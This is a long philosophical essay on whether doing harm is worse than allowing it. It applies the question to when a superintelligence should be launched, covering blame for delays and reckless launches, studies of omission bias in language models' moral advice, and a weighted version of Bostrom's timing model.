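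Someone who thinks the intuition is only loss aversion could instead measure losses against what would happen if you did nothing. In that case the five passengers would die of snakebite, so saving them counts as a gain, while harm to the person on the road counts as a loss. This version fits Kamm's case, but it no longer explains the distinction away. Kamm herself separates doing from allowing in roughly this way, by comparing what we do with what would have happened without us, and calling that comparison loss aversion doesn't show that it's a mistake.

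### Does the moral verdict come first?

People's moral judgments can affect whether they describe behavior as doing harm or allowing it, although that distinction is supposed to inform the judgments. *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments* (Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008) reports two experiments in which people who thought behavior was morally bad were more likely to describe it as doing harm than as allowing it. Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues (2020) found something similar for end-of-life decisions.

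This could explain why each side in the debate says the other kills people. Someone who already thinks a ban is outrageous will naturally say that it kills patients, but it is circular to then argue that the ban is outrageous because it kills patients. The same is true of someone who starts out angry at AI companies and describes any launch as an attack on the public. A good precaution is to classify a similar imaginary case in which our sympathies are reversed, such as a ban on a technology we dislike.

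Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues, in *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, found that an agent's intentions affected whether people thought an act was wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they called it a killing. They conclude that people don't base their moral judgment of an act on whether they classify it as a killing. If so, surveys in which people condemn an act and also call it killing give the doctrine less support than they seem to.

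Judgments about causes seem to matter more. In the tennis story, of the 26 students who thought silence was less bad and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said that John played a smaller part in causing the stomach ache when he stayed silent, and that this explained their rating. Cushman and Young (2011) conclude from their own experiments that acts seem worse than omissions mainly because people think acts cause more of the harm. They regard this as an ordinary judgment about causes, not a specifically moral one.

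That would count against the doctrine only if causing harm didn't matter morally. Spranca and colleagues think the students used the wrong idea of a cause and should have asked whether another option would have led to a different result. But on this test Sassan wouldn't count as causing Victor's death, because a second assassin would have shot Victor anyway, so the students' idea of a cause handles that case better.

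Many experiments also force people to choose between doing and allowing, though ordinary judgment may be less simple. *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, 2014) argues from survey results that people treat removing a barrier to harm as a separate category, both in how they describe it and how they judge it. A poll that offered only two answers, that a ban on superintelligence kills patients or that it lets them die, would therefore leave out the answer some people would choose. People's use of a third category doesn't prove that it is morally distinct.

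Experiments in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (2008) give another reason to be careful with polls. Participants judged policies that deliberately harmed a resource to prevent greater harm to it, and policies that allowed the greater harm to happen. When people saw only one policy, their approval of doing harm depended partly on how strongly they believed in moral rules. When they saw both, the total harm affected their approval, but whether the policy did or allowed the harm didn't.

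This seems to favor people who count only lives saved and lost, since we usually judge better when we can see all the options. But a resource has no right to a say in what happens to it, so these cases leave out Quinn's main reason for objecting to harm. The students who read about the tennis player also saw both endings together, and most of them still thought it was worse to act. The comparison does suggest that a poll that describes only the launch of a superintelligence could give quite different results from one that also describes the delay.

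### What a debunking argument can show

A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. If you learn that your thermometer is broken and always reads 20 degrees, you should stop trusting it, but the temperature may still be 20 degrees. Similarly, if our intuition that killing is worse than letting die comes from loss aversion, we lose a reason to believe it, but we don't gain a reason to believe that the two are equally bad.

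There may still be other reasons to believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Quinn's argument about people's say over their own bodies also relies on an intuition, that our bodies are ours, but loss aversion doesn't obviously explain that intuition. A critic would therefore have to show what is wrong with the argument itself.

The philosopher Camilla Colombo takes a middle position. In 2018 she argued that Kamm can't prove that her way of drawing the distinction is safe from framing effects without first assuming a particular account of the distinction. But Colombo still thought we could generally trust our intuitions, even if wording affects them in borderline cases. In 2024 she suggested that the distinction is a useful rule of thumb for noticing when people are especially responsible for a harm. She thinks it is reliable in standard cases, but less so in unusual cases or ones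 described in too little detail.

A single decision to launch a superintelligence for all of humanity would be a very unusual case. We learned to tell doing from allowing by watching people push, feed, rescue and abandon one another. None of us has watched anyone launch a machine that might cure everyone or kill everyone, and we would have to judge the decision from a description that left out most of what mattered, such as how the machine was trained. If Colombo is right, we should have less confidence in a strong feeling that launching would be killing, or that waiting would be, than in the feeling that it's wrong to push Bob into the river.

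If unusual cases make our judgments unreliable, both sides should be less confident, including people who want to launch early. Many people find it obvious that more years of life are better, but that intuition also comes from ordinary cases, such as choosing between two medicines. Calculations on which a 90% chance of killing everyone could be worth taking are also far outside the cases in which we know how to check them.

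We can be more confident about parts of the decision that resemble ordinary cases. Hiding a known defect from the public is wrong whether the product is a car or a superintelligence, and so is blocking a proven cure to protect a rival's profits.

None of the experiments described here asked anyone about launching or withholding a superintelligence, or about blame for using AI too slowly or too hastily. The closest study, *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports that both people and language models are biased toward blaming driverless cars. If people judge machines more harshly than human drivers, they might be horrified by a failed launch partly because a machine caused the harm. Researchers could test this by describing the same risk as coming from a machine, a virus or a new drug.

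### Asking a chatbot

Officials who are unsure whether to wait may ask a language model for advice. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 285 Americans. The models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing in moral dilemmas. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

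Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the biases reappeared when the researchers used reworded dilemmas and everyday problems from Reddit. To find the source, the researchers compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. The version trained to be a chatbot showed both biases, but the version without that training didn't, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. So companies may have introduced the biases while trying to make their models behave well. Maier notes that the researchers didn't test whether the advice changed what anyone did.

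Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested more models on 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions. In the first version of one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend is waiting for permission to end its suffering. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both times, neither giving permission nor objecting, lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and count two "yes" answers as a bias toward action.

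Rates of omission bias ranged from 6% to 55% across models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it in 18% of the dilemmas and Grok 4.3 in 12%. Larger models showed it less often than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% in the smaller model and 11% in the larger one. But a low rate didn't always mean consistent advice, since Gemini 2.0 Flash showed omission bias in only 6% of cases and a bias toward action in 23%.

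Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas likely to produce the bias, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions. It's also debatable whether two "no" answers are always a mistake. Someone might think you shouldn't order a killing but needn't interfere with a friend who has decided on one, which is close to what believers in the doctrine say about harm to people. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't show whether acting or not acting is morally better.

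Newer models may do better than the ones in these studies. Small details can also distort any test of this kind. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers.

An official could guard against this by asking the model, in separate conversations, whether to approve a launch and whether to block one that is already scheduled. If the model answers "no" to both, its advice depends on which option is the default, and the official shouldn't rely on it. Asking the model to imagine the opposite default is a poor substitute. When Lee and colleagues tried that, Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of omission bias rose from 6% to 68%.

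## Who is more to blame, those who wait or those who act too soon?

Someone can accept that launching a superintelligence is harder to justify than withholding it and still think that the people who withhold it may deserve just as much blame. Quinn defends the constraint against doing harm, but he thinks blame depends mostly on motive and expected harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his example of a police break-in. A search warrant is enough to override your right to keep out the police, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a neighbor.

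A patient's right to help is also fairly easy to override, and danger to other people may be enough. But an official who blocks a safe system for a bribe isn't protecting anyone from danger. Suppose a developer launches a dangerous system for a bonus, and the official and the developer each expect a thousand people to die as a result. Quinn's view gives us little reason to blame the developer more than the official.

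Some people will disagree. Michael Moore, for example, thinks the father who poisons his son is worse than the mother who withholds the antidote, although both want the insurance money. Quinn could accept a small difference, because he doesn't say that motive and expected harm are the only things that matter. But a small difference wouldn't much reduce the blame of an official who let a thousand people die for money.

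The constraint can also affect blame indirectly. *Harm and Justification in Negligence* discusses defendants who knowingly take a deadly risk for a reason that almost justifies it. They are guilty of manslaughter, just like defendants who had no reason at all. If a driver speeds to get an injured friend to a hospital and kills a cyclist, a small difference in how badly the friend was hurt could decide whether the driver is guilty.

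If launching requires a stronger reason than waiting, the same reason might justify a delay but fall just short of justifying a launch. A court might then convict the developer who launched and clear the official who delayed. But a developer whose reason was nearly good enough surely deserves much less blame than one who launched for the money, even if both are guilty of the same crime.

### Knowledge and control

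Bonicalzi and De Caro (2024), in *Agency without Action*, distinguish two approaches to responsibility. In theories based on control, responsibility depends on whether people knew enough and had enough command of their own behavior, while in theories based on quality of will it depends on what the behavior reveals about their values. The two approaches usually lead to the same judgment. A developer who reads that a system is dangerous and launches it anyway deserves blame under both, as does an official who takes a bribe.

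People can disagree about whether to blame someone who doesn't notice what they are failing to do. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* gives the example of people who leave a dog in the car on a hot day. They seem to lack both awareness and control, yet most of us blame them. One explanation is that they are to blame for an earlier choice, such as ignoring their habit of forgetting things. Similarly, ignorance is no excuse for a company that canceled the tests that would have revealed a danger, or for an agency that never asked about the patients who are waiting.

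Once a system exists, its developer can find out much more about it than anyone else, because the developer can run tests and read the records, while officials mostly see what the developer shows them. Ignorance is therefore a better excuse for officials than for the developer, at least until officials have the power to demand the test results.

Control is harder to define. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, uses the example of a driver who turns right. The driver has "guidance control" by steering the car, and also has "regulative control" if they could have steered it left. If, unknown to the driver, the car would have gone right anyway, the driver lacks regulative control, but Fischer thinks guidance control is enough for responsibility. On this view, a chief executive who willingly launches a dangerous system can't escape blame by showing that investors would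 have forced the launch anyway.

Fischer later developed this theory with Mark Ravizza. They think people guide an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons, including moral ones (Clarke 2011, *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*). For a company, we could ask whether any test result would have made the directors postpone the launch. If they had promised the system to so many customers that no result could stop them, they may have lost this kind of control, though they would still deserve blame for making the promises.

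### When help would have failed anyway

People who wait sometimes have an excuse that people who launch don't. In a case called Sharks, John sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. He doesn't know that there are sharks in the water, which would have eaten him before he reached the child. Clarke and Fischer think John is responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save the child. Fischer also discusses Alison McIntyre's example of a forest ranger who is too lazy to start a backfire that might stop a forest fire. Unknown to the ranger, the truck's fuel tank is empty and the matches are wet, so the forest would have burned anyway.

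An official who delays a superintelligence out of laziness might be in the same position. If the system would have found no cures, or would have harmed the people using it, the delay didn't cause the patients' deaths, and the official is to blame only for not caring about them. If the system would have worked, the official also shares responsibility for their deaths. We may never find out whether it would have worked, but we can still say that the official behaved badly.

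The excuse doesn't work if the obstacle would only have affected the person's decision. In another version of the story, which Clarke calls Sloth, there are no sharks, but someone is monitoring John's thoughts and would stop him from deciding to help. They never have to, because John doesn't consider helping. Clarke thinks John can be responsible for not saving the child in this case. So if an official blocks a safe system without considering whether to allow it, it's no defense that lobbyists would have stopped the official from deciding to allow it.

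Officials who could have approved a working system also can't say that they had nothing to do with the deaths, because they chose not to prevent them. Bennett thinks only a muddle could make such a denial seem much like "I could have prevented it, but I did not".

### Motives and the use of time

A company can launch a well-tested system for profit without doing anything wrong, even though profit sounds like a worse motive than concern for the public. It is to blame if rivalry or the desire for profit leads it to ignore signs of danger. A reviewer can also be to blame for waiting if they have seen enough evidence but keep asking for more to protect themselves from reproach.

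Haggstrom thinks that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is probably driven more by glory and ambition than by money. He points to the end of Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he thinks Amodei comes across as a kind of superhero leading humanity to a glorious future. He worries that such motives will make Bostrom's case for an early launch look better to Amodei than it is. But he commends Amodei for writing so openly about the risks. The tone of a closing paragraph is also weak evidence of anyone's motives. It would be better to look at what people do when the evidence goes against their interests, such as whether an executive postpones a launch after a bad test.

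People who wait also show how much they care by what they do with the time. A year's delay leaves the same number of patients without a cure whether researchers spend it testing the system or doing nothing. So a government that pauses development but pays for no safety research and never says what would end the pause deserves blame, even if it was right to pause.

Restraint doesn't always deserve much credit, either. Fischer describes a thug who decides not to rob an old man in a parked car, unaware that five armed gangsters guarding the car would have shot him if he had tried. The thug may be responsible for the decision, but not for the fact that he didn't rob the man. Similarly, a company that decides against a launch that regulators would have stopped can take credit for a good decision, but not for preventing a disaster.

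### A rival would have launched anyway

Howard-Snyder's assassin, Sassan, kills Victor even though a second assassin is ready to do it. Another of her cases, in the 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is more directly about blame. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his friend Hans would have done the same at the same time. Howard-Snyder writes that this "in no way diminishes Franz's wrongdoing".

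In a larger-scale example from Whittle's *Responsibility in Context* (2017), Elizabeth destroys a city with a missile, but if she hadn't, Carla would have launched one with exactly the same result. Elizabeth seems clearly responsible for destroying the city. Similarly, a company that launches a dangerous superintelligence is responsible for the deaths it causes, even if a rival was about to launch one just as dangerous.

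The excuse that a harm would have happened anyway sometimes works better for people who wait than for people who act. Whittle quotes a principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, on which we can be responsible for a result of our actions even if it would have happened anyway, but not for a result of our omissions if it would have happened anyway. On this principle, a company that held back a safe system would not be responsible for the deaths of patients the system could have saved if regulators would never have allowed it. Whittle rejects the principle as a general rule because it gives the wrong answer when two people both fail to act.

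A rival can also give a company a justification for launching, not just an excuse. Suppose the company's system has a 5% chance of killing everyone, the rival's has a 20% chance, and launching first would stop the rival. Launching would then make everyone safer. But the company would need good evidence that its system is less dangerous and that launching first would stop the rival, and it has a strong incentive to believe both without evidence. It should also try something less dangerous first, such as warning the government about the rival's system.

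### Nobody's delay killed anyone in particular

Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, describes two workers at a chemical plant. A leak will cause an explosion unless they press buttons in separate rooms at the same moment. They have no time to contact each other, and each decides to keep reading a magazine. After the explosion, each could truthfully say that pressing their own button would not have prevented it.

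Sartorio thinks both workers are responsible, since otherwise each worker's bad behavior would excuse the other's. If the second button had instead been automatic and had jammed, the first worker would be lucky, like John on the beach, and responsible only for not trying.

Sartorio also argues that neither worker's failure caused the explosion, so people can be responsible for things they didn't cause. Whittle disagrees, because she thinks what counts as a cause depends partly on what we can expect of people, and we expect workers at a chemical plant to press their buttons. But she also holds both workers responsible. She thinks the first worker would still be responsible even if the second were so lazy that there was never any chance of help, unless the first worker knew this.

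Suppose two agencies must both approve a superintelligence that tests have shown to be safe, and both ignore the application. Neither can use the other's inaction as an excuse, unless it had very good reason to be sure the other would never approve.

The excuse is even worse when the delays add up. Suppose ten offices review the application one after another and each wastes a week, so that each makes the patients wait a week longer. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.2 million people die in a week. Even if the system would have saved only a tenth of them, about 120,000 people die because of each office's idle week.

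Nobody could name those people, but that isn't much of an excuse either. If a factory poisons a river and cancer becomes more common downstream, the owners are to blame, even if doctors can't tell which patients would have been healthy without the poison.

### Bad luck

Zipursky points out that luck raises the same problem in criminal law, the law of negligence and everyday morality. Courts have traditionally punished murderers more severely than people who did the same thing but happened to miss. Careless drivers have to pay damages only if they injure someone. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel argued that we often judge people this way outside the courts too.

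Bad luck is a good excuse for developers who did everything they reasonably could to make a launch safe, but not for reckless ones, because the chance of a disaster was the reason they shouldn't have launched. As with Unruh's two speeding drivers, a company whose gamble kills people owes more compensation than one that took the same gamble and was lucky, but it's hard to see why its directors are worse people.

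A company also can't count every failure as luck. Sartorio thinks a jammed button can be luck for the worker, but a colleague's ignoring a button is not. If a company skips its own tests and its outside auditor is careless too, they share the blame for what they missed.

### Deaths that nobody notices

If a launch failed, the date and the name of whoever approved it would be on record, and investigators could probably work out what the system did. Deaths from delay are much harder to trace. If someone dies of cancer while officials are reviewing a superintelligence, the death certificate will list cancer as the cause and won't mention the delay.

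In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send money to save a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, but hardly care if hospitals get worse without a tax and a few more patients die as a result. Later experiments on donations have had mixed results, and a large replication of the best-known one found no effect, so people may not feel much more generous toward victims they can identify. Officials still have a reason to worry about identifiable victims, because it's much easier to hold an inquiry into a death that somebody can trace to a decision.

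Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA, complained in 1974 that Congress had held countless hearings to criticize the approval of drugs, and none about a failure to approve one. If officials mainly want to avoid blame, they will make patients wait too long. Patients can change the pressure on officials by organizing, as in 1988, when more than a thousand AIDS activists protested at FDA headquarters to demand faster access to drugs. Those activists could name the drugs they wanted, but people who might benefit from a superintelligence don't know what it would discover.

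Extinction reverses these incentives, because nobody would be left to hold an inquiry or sue. An official who cared only about blame would worry more about a launch that killed a thousand people than about one that killed everyone. A company could go bankrupt paying damages to a thousand families, but it would pay nothing if everyone died. The directors would die too, which should deter most of them from a launch they thought might cause extinction. It might not deter a director who was already dying, or who was sure that a rival would kill everyone anyway.

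People who wait, on the other hand, will face their critics. If they prevent a catastrophe, nobody will see what they prevented, and the families of patients who died during the wait may blame them for being too cautious.

The threat of blame afterward therefore can't do much to prevent the worst launches, and governments need to hold developers to account in advance. The Model Penal Code, an influential guide for American lawmakers, makes it a crime to recklessly put someone in danger of death, even if nobody gets hurt. Legislators could likewise make it a crime to prepare an untested superintelligence for launch, so that prosecutors could act before the launch.

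### Four cases

Suppose a company has finished a superintelligence. On the evidence so far, it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a year of tests and repairs would reduce this to 0.1%. If it works, it will prevent at most 62 million deaths a year. (The percentages are invented to make the comparison easy.)

In the careful delay, the company spends the year on the tests and repairs. In the idle delay, it does nothing for a year because it wants to keep selling an older product, so the tests will still take another year. In the careful launch, it completes the work, most of the world's people agree to the remaining risk, and the system kills everyone anyway. In the reckless launch, it skips the work to beat a rival, and the system turns out to be safe.

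| Case | Permissible? | Blame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful delay | Yes, clearly | None | Up to 62 million people die waiting |
| Careful launch that fails | Probably | Little or none | Everyone dies |
| Idle delay | No, because the company should have been testing | Serious | Up to 62 million people die for nothing |
| Reckless launch that succeeds | No, by a wide margin | The most | Cures arrive a year early |

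The careful delay is easy to justify, because the tests lower expected deaths by about 790 million. The careful launch is more debatable, because a 0.1% risk still means eight million expected deaths. Someone who thinks the constraint forbids even small risks of killing would say the company shouldn't have launched. But the company deserves little blame for causing the worst harm in history, because it took great care and asked people first.

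The idle delay is harder to classify. The company was right not to launch an untested system that year, just as it was in the careful delay, but it was wrong to leave the system untested. If the system would have failed whatever the company did, the company isn't responsible for the patients' deaths, but it is still to blame for not trying to help them.

On Quinn's view, the company that launched recklessly deserves more blame than the one that delayed idly. Both acted for selfish reasons, but the reckless company raised the expected number of deaths by at least 730 million, even after we subtract the people it could save by launching a year early. The idle company would have to waste about 12 years to do as much expected harm, and the two would then be about equally to blame.

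Most people would probably judge these companies differently at the time. The reckless company would have cured millions of patients, who would be grateful, and its competitors might decide that testing was a waste of time. Airlines and regulators investigate near misses as well as crashes, and a government should likewise investigate a lucky launch before another company copies it.

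## Should the distinction affect the timing decision, and by how much?

If doing harm is worse than allowing it, a company with a finished superintelligence should wait longer to launch it than Bostrom's calculations suggest, because they weigh the two equally. How much longer depends on how strict the constraint against doing harm is and which of the victims' losses the constraint covers.

### The case for counting every death alike

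Consequentialists would choose the date that minimizes the expected years of life lost, whatever the cause. The same reasoning has an uncomfortable result in war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if doing harm is no worse than allowing it, nobody should object to bombing innocent civilians when this would reduce the total number of deaths.

Persson's charge of moral self-indulgence, which he makes against people who give priority to their own victims, also applies to waiting. Suppose a director keeps a system locked up for ten extra years to avoid being the one who kills people. About 620 million people would die in that time. If the system could have saved most of them, the director seems to care more about not being a killer than about those people. According to Haji's review of Persson's 2013 book, *From Morality to the End of Reason*, Persson thinks the preference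 for allowing harm over doing it belongs to a common-sense morality with deep roots in evolution.

The charge is fair if the director is thinking about their own conscience, but much less fair if they are thinking about the people a failed launch would kill.

A stronger reason to count deaths alike is that the same people face both dangers. In Bostrom's basic model, everyone has 40 years left on average and might die during the wait or in the launch, so nobody is sacrificed to save another group. If the company waits longer because it gives extra weight to deaths it causes, it lowers the life expectancy of everyone it is trying to protect. But in reality, people differ in age and in how much risk they would accept, and most have not agreed to let the company choose for them.

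### A claim not to be gambled with

Haggstrom (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no, and Haggstrom thinks AI companies have even more reason for restraint, partly because, unlike the driver, they don't ask the people they put at risk.

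Counting expected years of life also favors stopping in this example, so it doesn't show that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% risk of death reduces life expectancy by about five months, far more than five minutes. A better comparison is Bostrom's surgery patient, who may refuse an operation even when the odds are good.

For superintelligence, Haggstrom wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. But if nobody holds such a vote, or if the vote is close, people's claim not to be gambled with doesn't settle how long to wait.

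### How strict is the constraint?

An absolute constraint would forbid any launch that might kill someone. Safety work may keep lowering the risk without ever removing it, in which case the constraint would forbid the launch forever. Since a rule that strict would also forbid driving, its defenders usually ignore risks below some threshold. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, it takes about 13 years to fall below 1%, and about 55 years to fall below one in a million. A given threshold requires the same wait whether a thousand patients or a billion die in the meantime, which is hard to accept.

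People also disagree about where to put the threshold. Haggstrom reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction that someone would accept from AI their "Faust parameter". Aaronson puts his own at 2%, because other things threaten humanity too and AI might save us from them. Haggstrom gives no figure for his own, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double digits.

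Moderate believers in the constraint think it gives way when enough is at stake. *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* explains this by distinguishing infringements of a constraint from violations. Moderates think some infringements are permissible, and only the impermissible ones are violations.

Superintelligence could save billions of people, but that doesn't necessarily override the constraint against doing harm, because a failed launch could also kill billions. At a 20% risk, a launch would be expected to kill one person for every four it saved. Someone who would kill one person only if it saved at least a thousand would have to wait until the risk fell to about 0.1%, which would take nearly 24 years. The constraint would permit a launch much sooner if it depended on the total number of people saved instead of the ratio of people saved to people killed.

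A third option is to give finite extra weight to harm done by launching, as Lazar's method does. Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, objects that someone who can't know what is in her power has different actions to choose from than someone who does know, not just riskier versions of the same ones. A company that launches at a 20% risk has gambled with people's lives rather than committed a fifth of a killing, and the gamble may be wrong for reasons of its own.

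That seems right, and no weight can replace asking people first. But anyone who cares about both the patients and the victims of a failed launch has to compare them somehow, and a weight at least shows how a particular comparison would affect the launch date.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom keeps the life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years from his simpler calculation. They correspond to annual death rates of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1400 after a successful one. A launch today has a probability p₀ of killing everyone, and safety work lowers this to p₀e^(−rt) after t years. If the risk falls by 20% a year, r is −ln(0.8), or about 0.223.

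A person's life expectancy if the launch happens after t years is then:

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the time that people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living long enough to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. The total is highest at:

best wait = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

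Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year. The first year of safety work lowers it by four percentage points, which adds about 56 years of life expectancy. But people also have a 2.5% chance of dying that year, before the launch, which subtracts about 28 years, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. In the fourth year, the risk falls by only two points, and the gain is smaller than the loss. The best wait is about 3.2 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 9.8%.

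Slow progress on safety is a reason to give up waiting unless the starting risk is very high. Bostrom finds that with a 20% starting risk, the best wait is 2.6 years if the risk halves every year, but only eight months if it falls by 10% a year. If it doesn't fall at all, people should launch immediately, because waiting gains them nothing.

### Adding a weight for harm done

Bostrom's model doesn't distinguish between doing and allowing harm, but we can add the distinction by multiplying the harm a launch does by a weight, k. We also have to decide which lost years to weight. We could weight only the 40 years that the victims would have had without superintelligence, which fits Kamm's view of what victims lose, or all 1,400 years that a successful launch would have given them.

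Let A be the number of years that a successful launch adds, which is 1/m₁ − 1/m₀, or 1,360. Let B be the weighted loss when a launch kills someone. Then:

best wait = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)B/(m₀A)]

If the weight k applies only to the 40 ordinary years, B = 1/m₁ + (k − 1)/m₀. If it applies to all 1,400, B = k/m₁. With k = 10, B is 1,760 in the first case and 14,000 in the second.

| Weight (k) | Years it covers | Best wait | Risk at launch | Life expectancy |
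|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No extra weight | 3.2 years | 9.8% | 1,169 years |
| 10 | The 40 ordinary years | 4.2 years | 7.8% | 1,166 years |
| 100 | The 40 ordinary years | 9.2 years | 2.6% | 1,092 years |
| 10 | All 1,400 years | 13.5 years | 1.0% | 1,000 years |
| 100 | All 1,400 years | 23.8 years | 0.1% | 789 years |

The choice of baseline matters as much as the weight. A weight of ten on the ordinary years adds only one year to the wait and takes three years off people's life expectancy. The same weight on all 1,400 years adds about ten years to the wait and takes 169 years off life expectancy. We would need a weight of 316 on the ordinary years alone to get a wait that long.

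Kamm's view favors the shorter wait, but if a safer launch was coming ten years later, someone killed by the early one also loses a good chance of living to see it. If the same company would have carried out the later launch, the years it would have added to the victim's life still depended on the company's help. If someone else would have, the victim has a better claim to those years, and the weight should cover more than 40 years.

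The baseline matters much less to people who care less about the distant future. Bostrom often discounts future years by 3% a year. At that rate, a weight of ten leads to a wait of 11.8 years if it applies only to the ordinary years and 14 years if it applies to them all. The difference is small because the extra centuries count for little.

Bostrom's death rate is also too high for the next few years. A rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but implies that 200 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. The real figure is about 62 million, because most people alive today will die decades from now. The best date depends on how many people are dying around the time of the launch. Using the real figure raises the best wait from 3.2 years to about 8.4, and adds the same five years to every other wait in the table. This correction changes the best wait more than a weight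 of ten on the ordinary years does.

If most people agreed to the launch, the extra weight might apply only to harm to those who had not agreed. Suppose 60% agreed, and harm to the other 40% counted ten times as much over all 1,400 years. On the table's assumptions, the best wait would fall from 13.5 years to about ten.

### Can a company follow such a rule?

As long as the risk keeps falling toward zero, a finite weight only delays the launch. Even when the weight covers all 1,400 years, making it ten times larger delays the launch by only about ten more years. But if the risk stops falling, a finite weight can rule out a launch permanently. With a weight of ten on all the years, never launching is better than launching at any risk above 9.7%, and that threshold rises to 77% if the weight applies only to the ordinary years.

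Bostrom expects safety work to eventually become very slow. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers, or let computing power build up until AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous burst. People who give extra weight to harm done therefore have a strong reason to care about how a pause works as well as how long it lasts.

Bostrom also recommends deciding in advance how to respond to safety tests, instead of fixing a launch date. The company would launch once the evidence showed that the risk was low enough. The weights in the table can be used this way by treating the risk at launch as a ceiling. But the tests in his model usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, so a company could hardly tell whether it had met a ceiling of 7.8% or only one of 9.8%. It would be more likely to notice if the risk were far above 1%.

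A single company may not be able to wait that long anyway. Bostrom says any developer's lead over its competitors is a few months. A company that holds back for years will probably let somebody else launch first, unless its rivals also agree to wait or a government makes them.

### If a ban also does harm

The table assumes that waiting only allows deaths. This fits a company that holds back its own system for testing, but a government that bans the system may be harming the patients. If so, deaths during the wait need extra weight too, and the date depends on the ratio between the two weights. If both weights are ten and apply to all the years, they cancel out, and the best wait is 3.2 years again. If harm from the launch counts ten times and harm from the ban five times, the best wait is 6.3 years.

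The distinction could even favor launching early. Suppose a government would be doing harm if it banned a company's launch, but only allowing harm if it let the launch go ahead. If it then weighted the patients' deaths more than about twice as heavily, an immediate launch would be best, even at a 20% risk.

It would be odd if governments had to permit a danger because somebody else was creating it. Blocking a dangerous system is easier to justify than blocking a safe one, so the patients' deaths shouldn't get full weight while the danger is serious, but their weight should rise if tests keep going well.

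Bostrom discusses a different moral weight, which gives priority to the worst off. He thinks this generally favors an earlier launch, because old or sick people have less to lose from a failure and less time to wait.

### If we are unsure whether the distinction matters

Someone who can't decide between Quinn and the consequentialists might average the weights. If harm done is equally likely to count ten times as much as harm allowed or just as much, the average weight is 5.5. The best wait is then 3.7 years if the weight applies only to the ordinary years and 10.8 years if it applies to all years. Even a 10% chance that the higher weight is right would nearly double the wait in the second case, from 3.2 years to 6.1.

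A person can have serious doubts about the distinction and still have a reason to wait longer. But averaging across moral views gives too much influence to extreme ones. A 1% chance that harm done counts a million times as much as harm allowed would lead to a wait of more than 44 years. An absolute constraint works like an infinite weight, so anyone who gave it any chance of being right could never launch.

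That can't be a sensible way to decide, because a believer in an equally extreme duty to rescue people could use the same method to demand a launch today. One alternative is to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be right. The delegates would have to compromise, and none could win just by attaching enormous weight to their own view's concerns. The compromise might be several more years of testing, along with much more effort to help patients in the meantime.

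### If cures arrive during the wait

Limited AI systems might cure some diseases before anyone launches a superintelligence. With no extra weight, the best delay would rise from 3.2 years to 6.2 if these systems halved the death rate from the start, and to 14.5 if they cut it by 90%.

Better medicine also gives the constraint against doing harm more effect on the timing. A weight of ten on the ordinary years adds only one year to the wait at Bostrom's original death rate, but nearly six if medicine cuts that rate by nine-tenths. People would then expect to live another 400 years without superintelligence, so they would lose far more if a launch failed.

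Cures can affect the decision before they arrive. In Bostrom's example, we become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch in 50 years, since most people could expect to live that long. They would get 50 years of safety work while facing a risk of death equal to less than ten years at today's rates.

If ordinary medicine brought the death rate down to 1/1400, a launch would add no years of life. Bostrom thinks it could still be worth launching eventually, because a superintelligence might also make life much better. In his fuller model, this drop in deaths makes the best pause longer, but not dramatically, partly because he discounts later years and partly because he assumes that most of the safety gains come soon after the system is finished.

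Limited systems could also make the wait more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons. If they doubled the death rate, the best wait in the basic model would fall to less than six months.

### People who are not yet born

All these figures count only people alive today. Bostrom left future people for later work, which he says in the forum version of his paper "might never get done".

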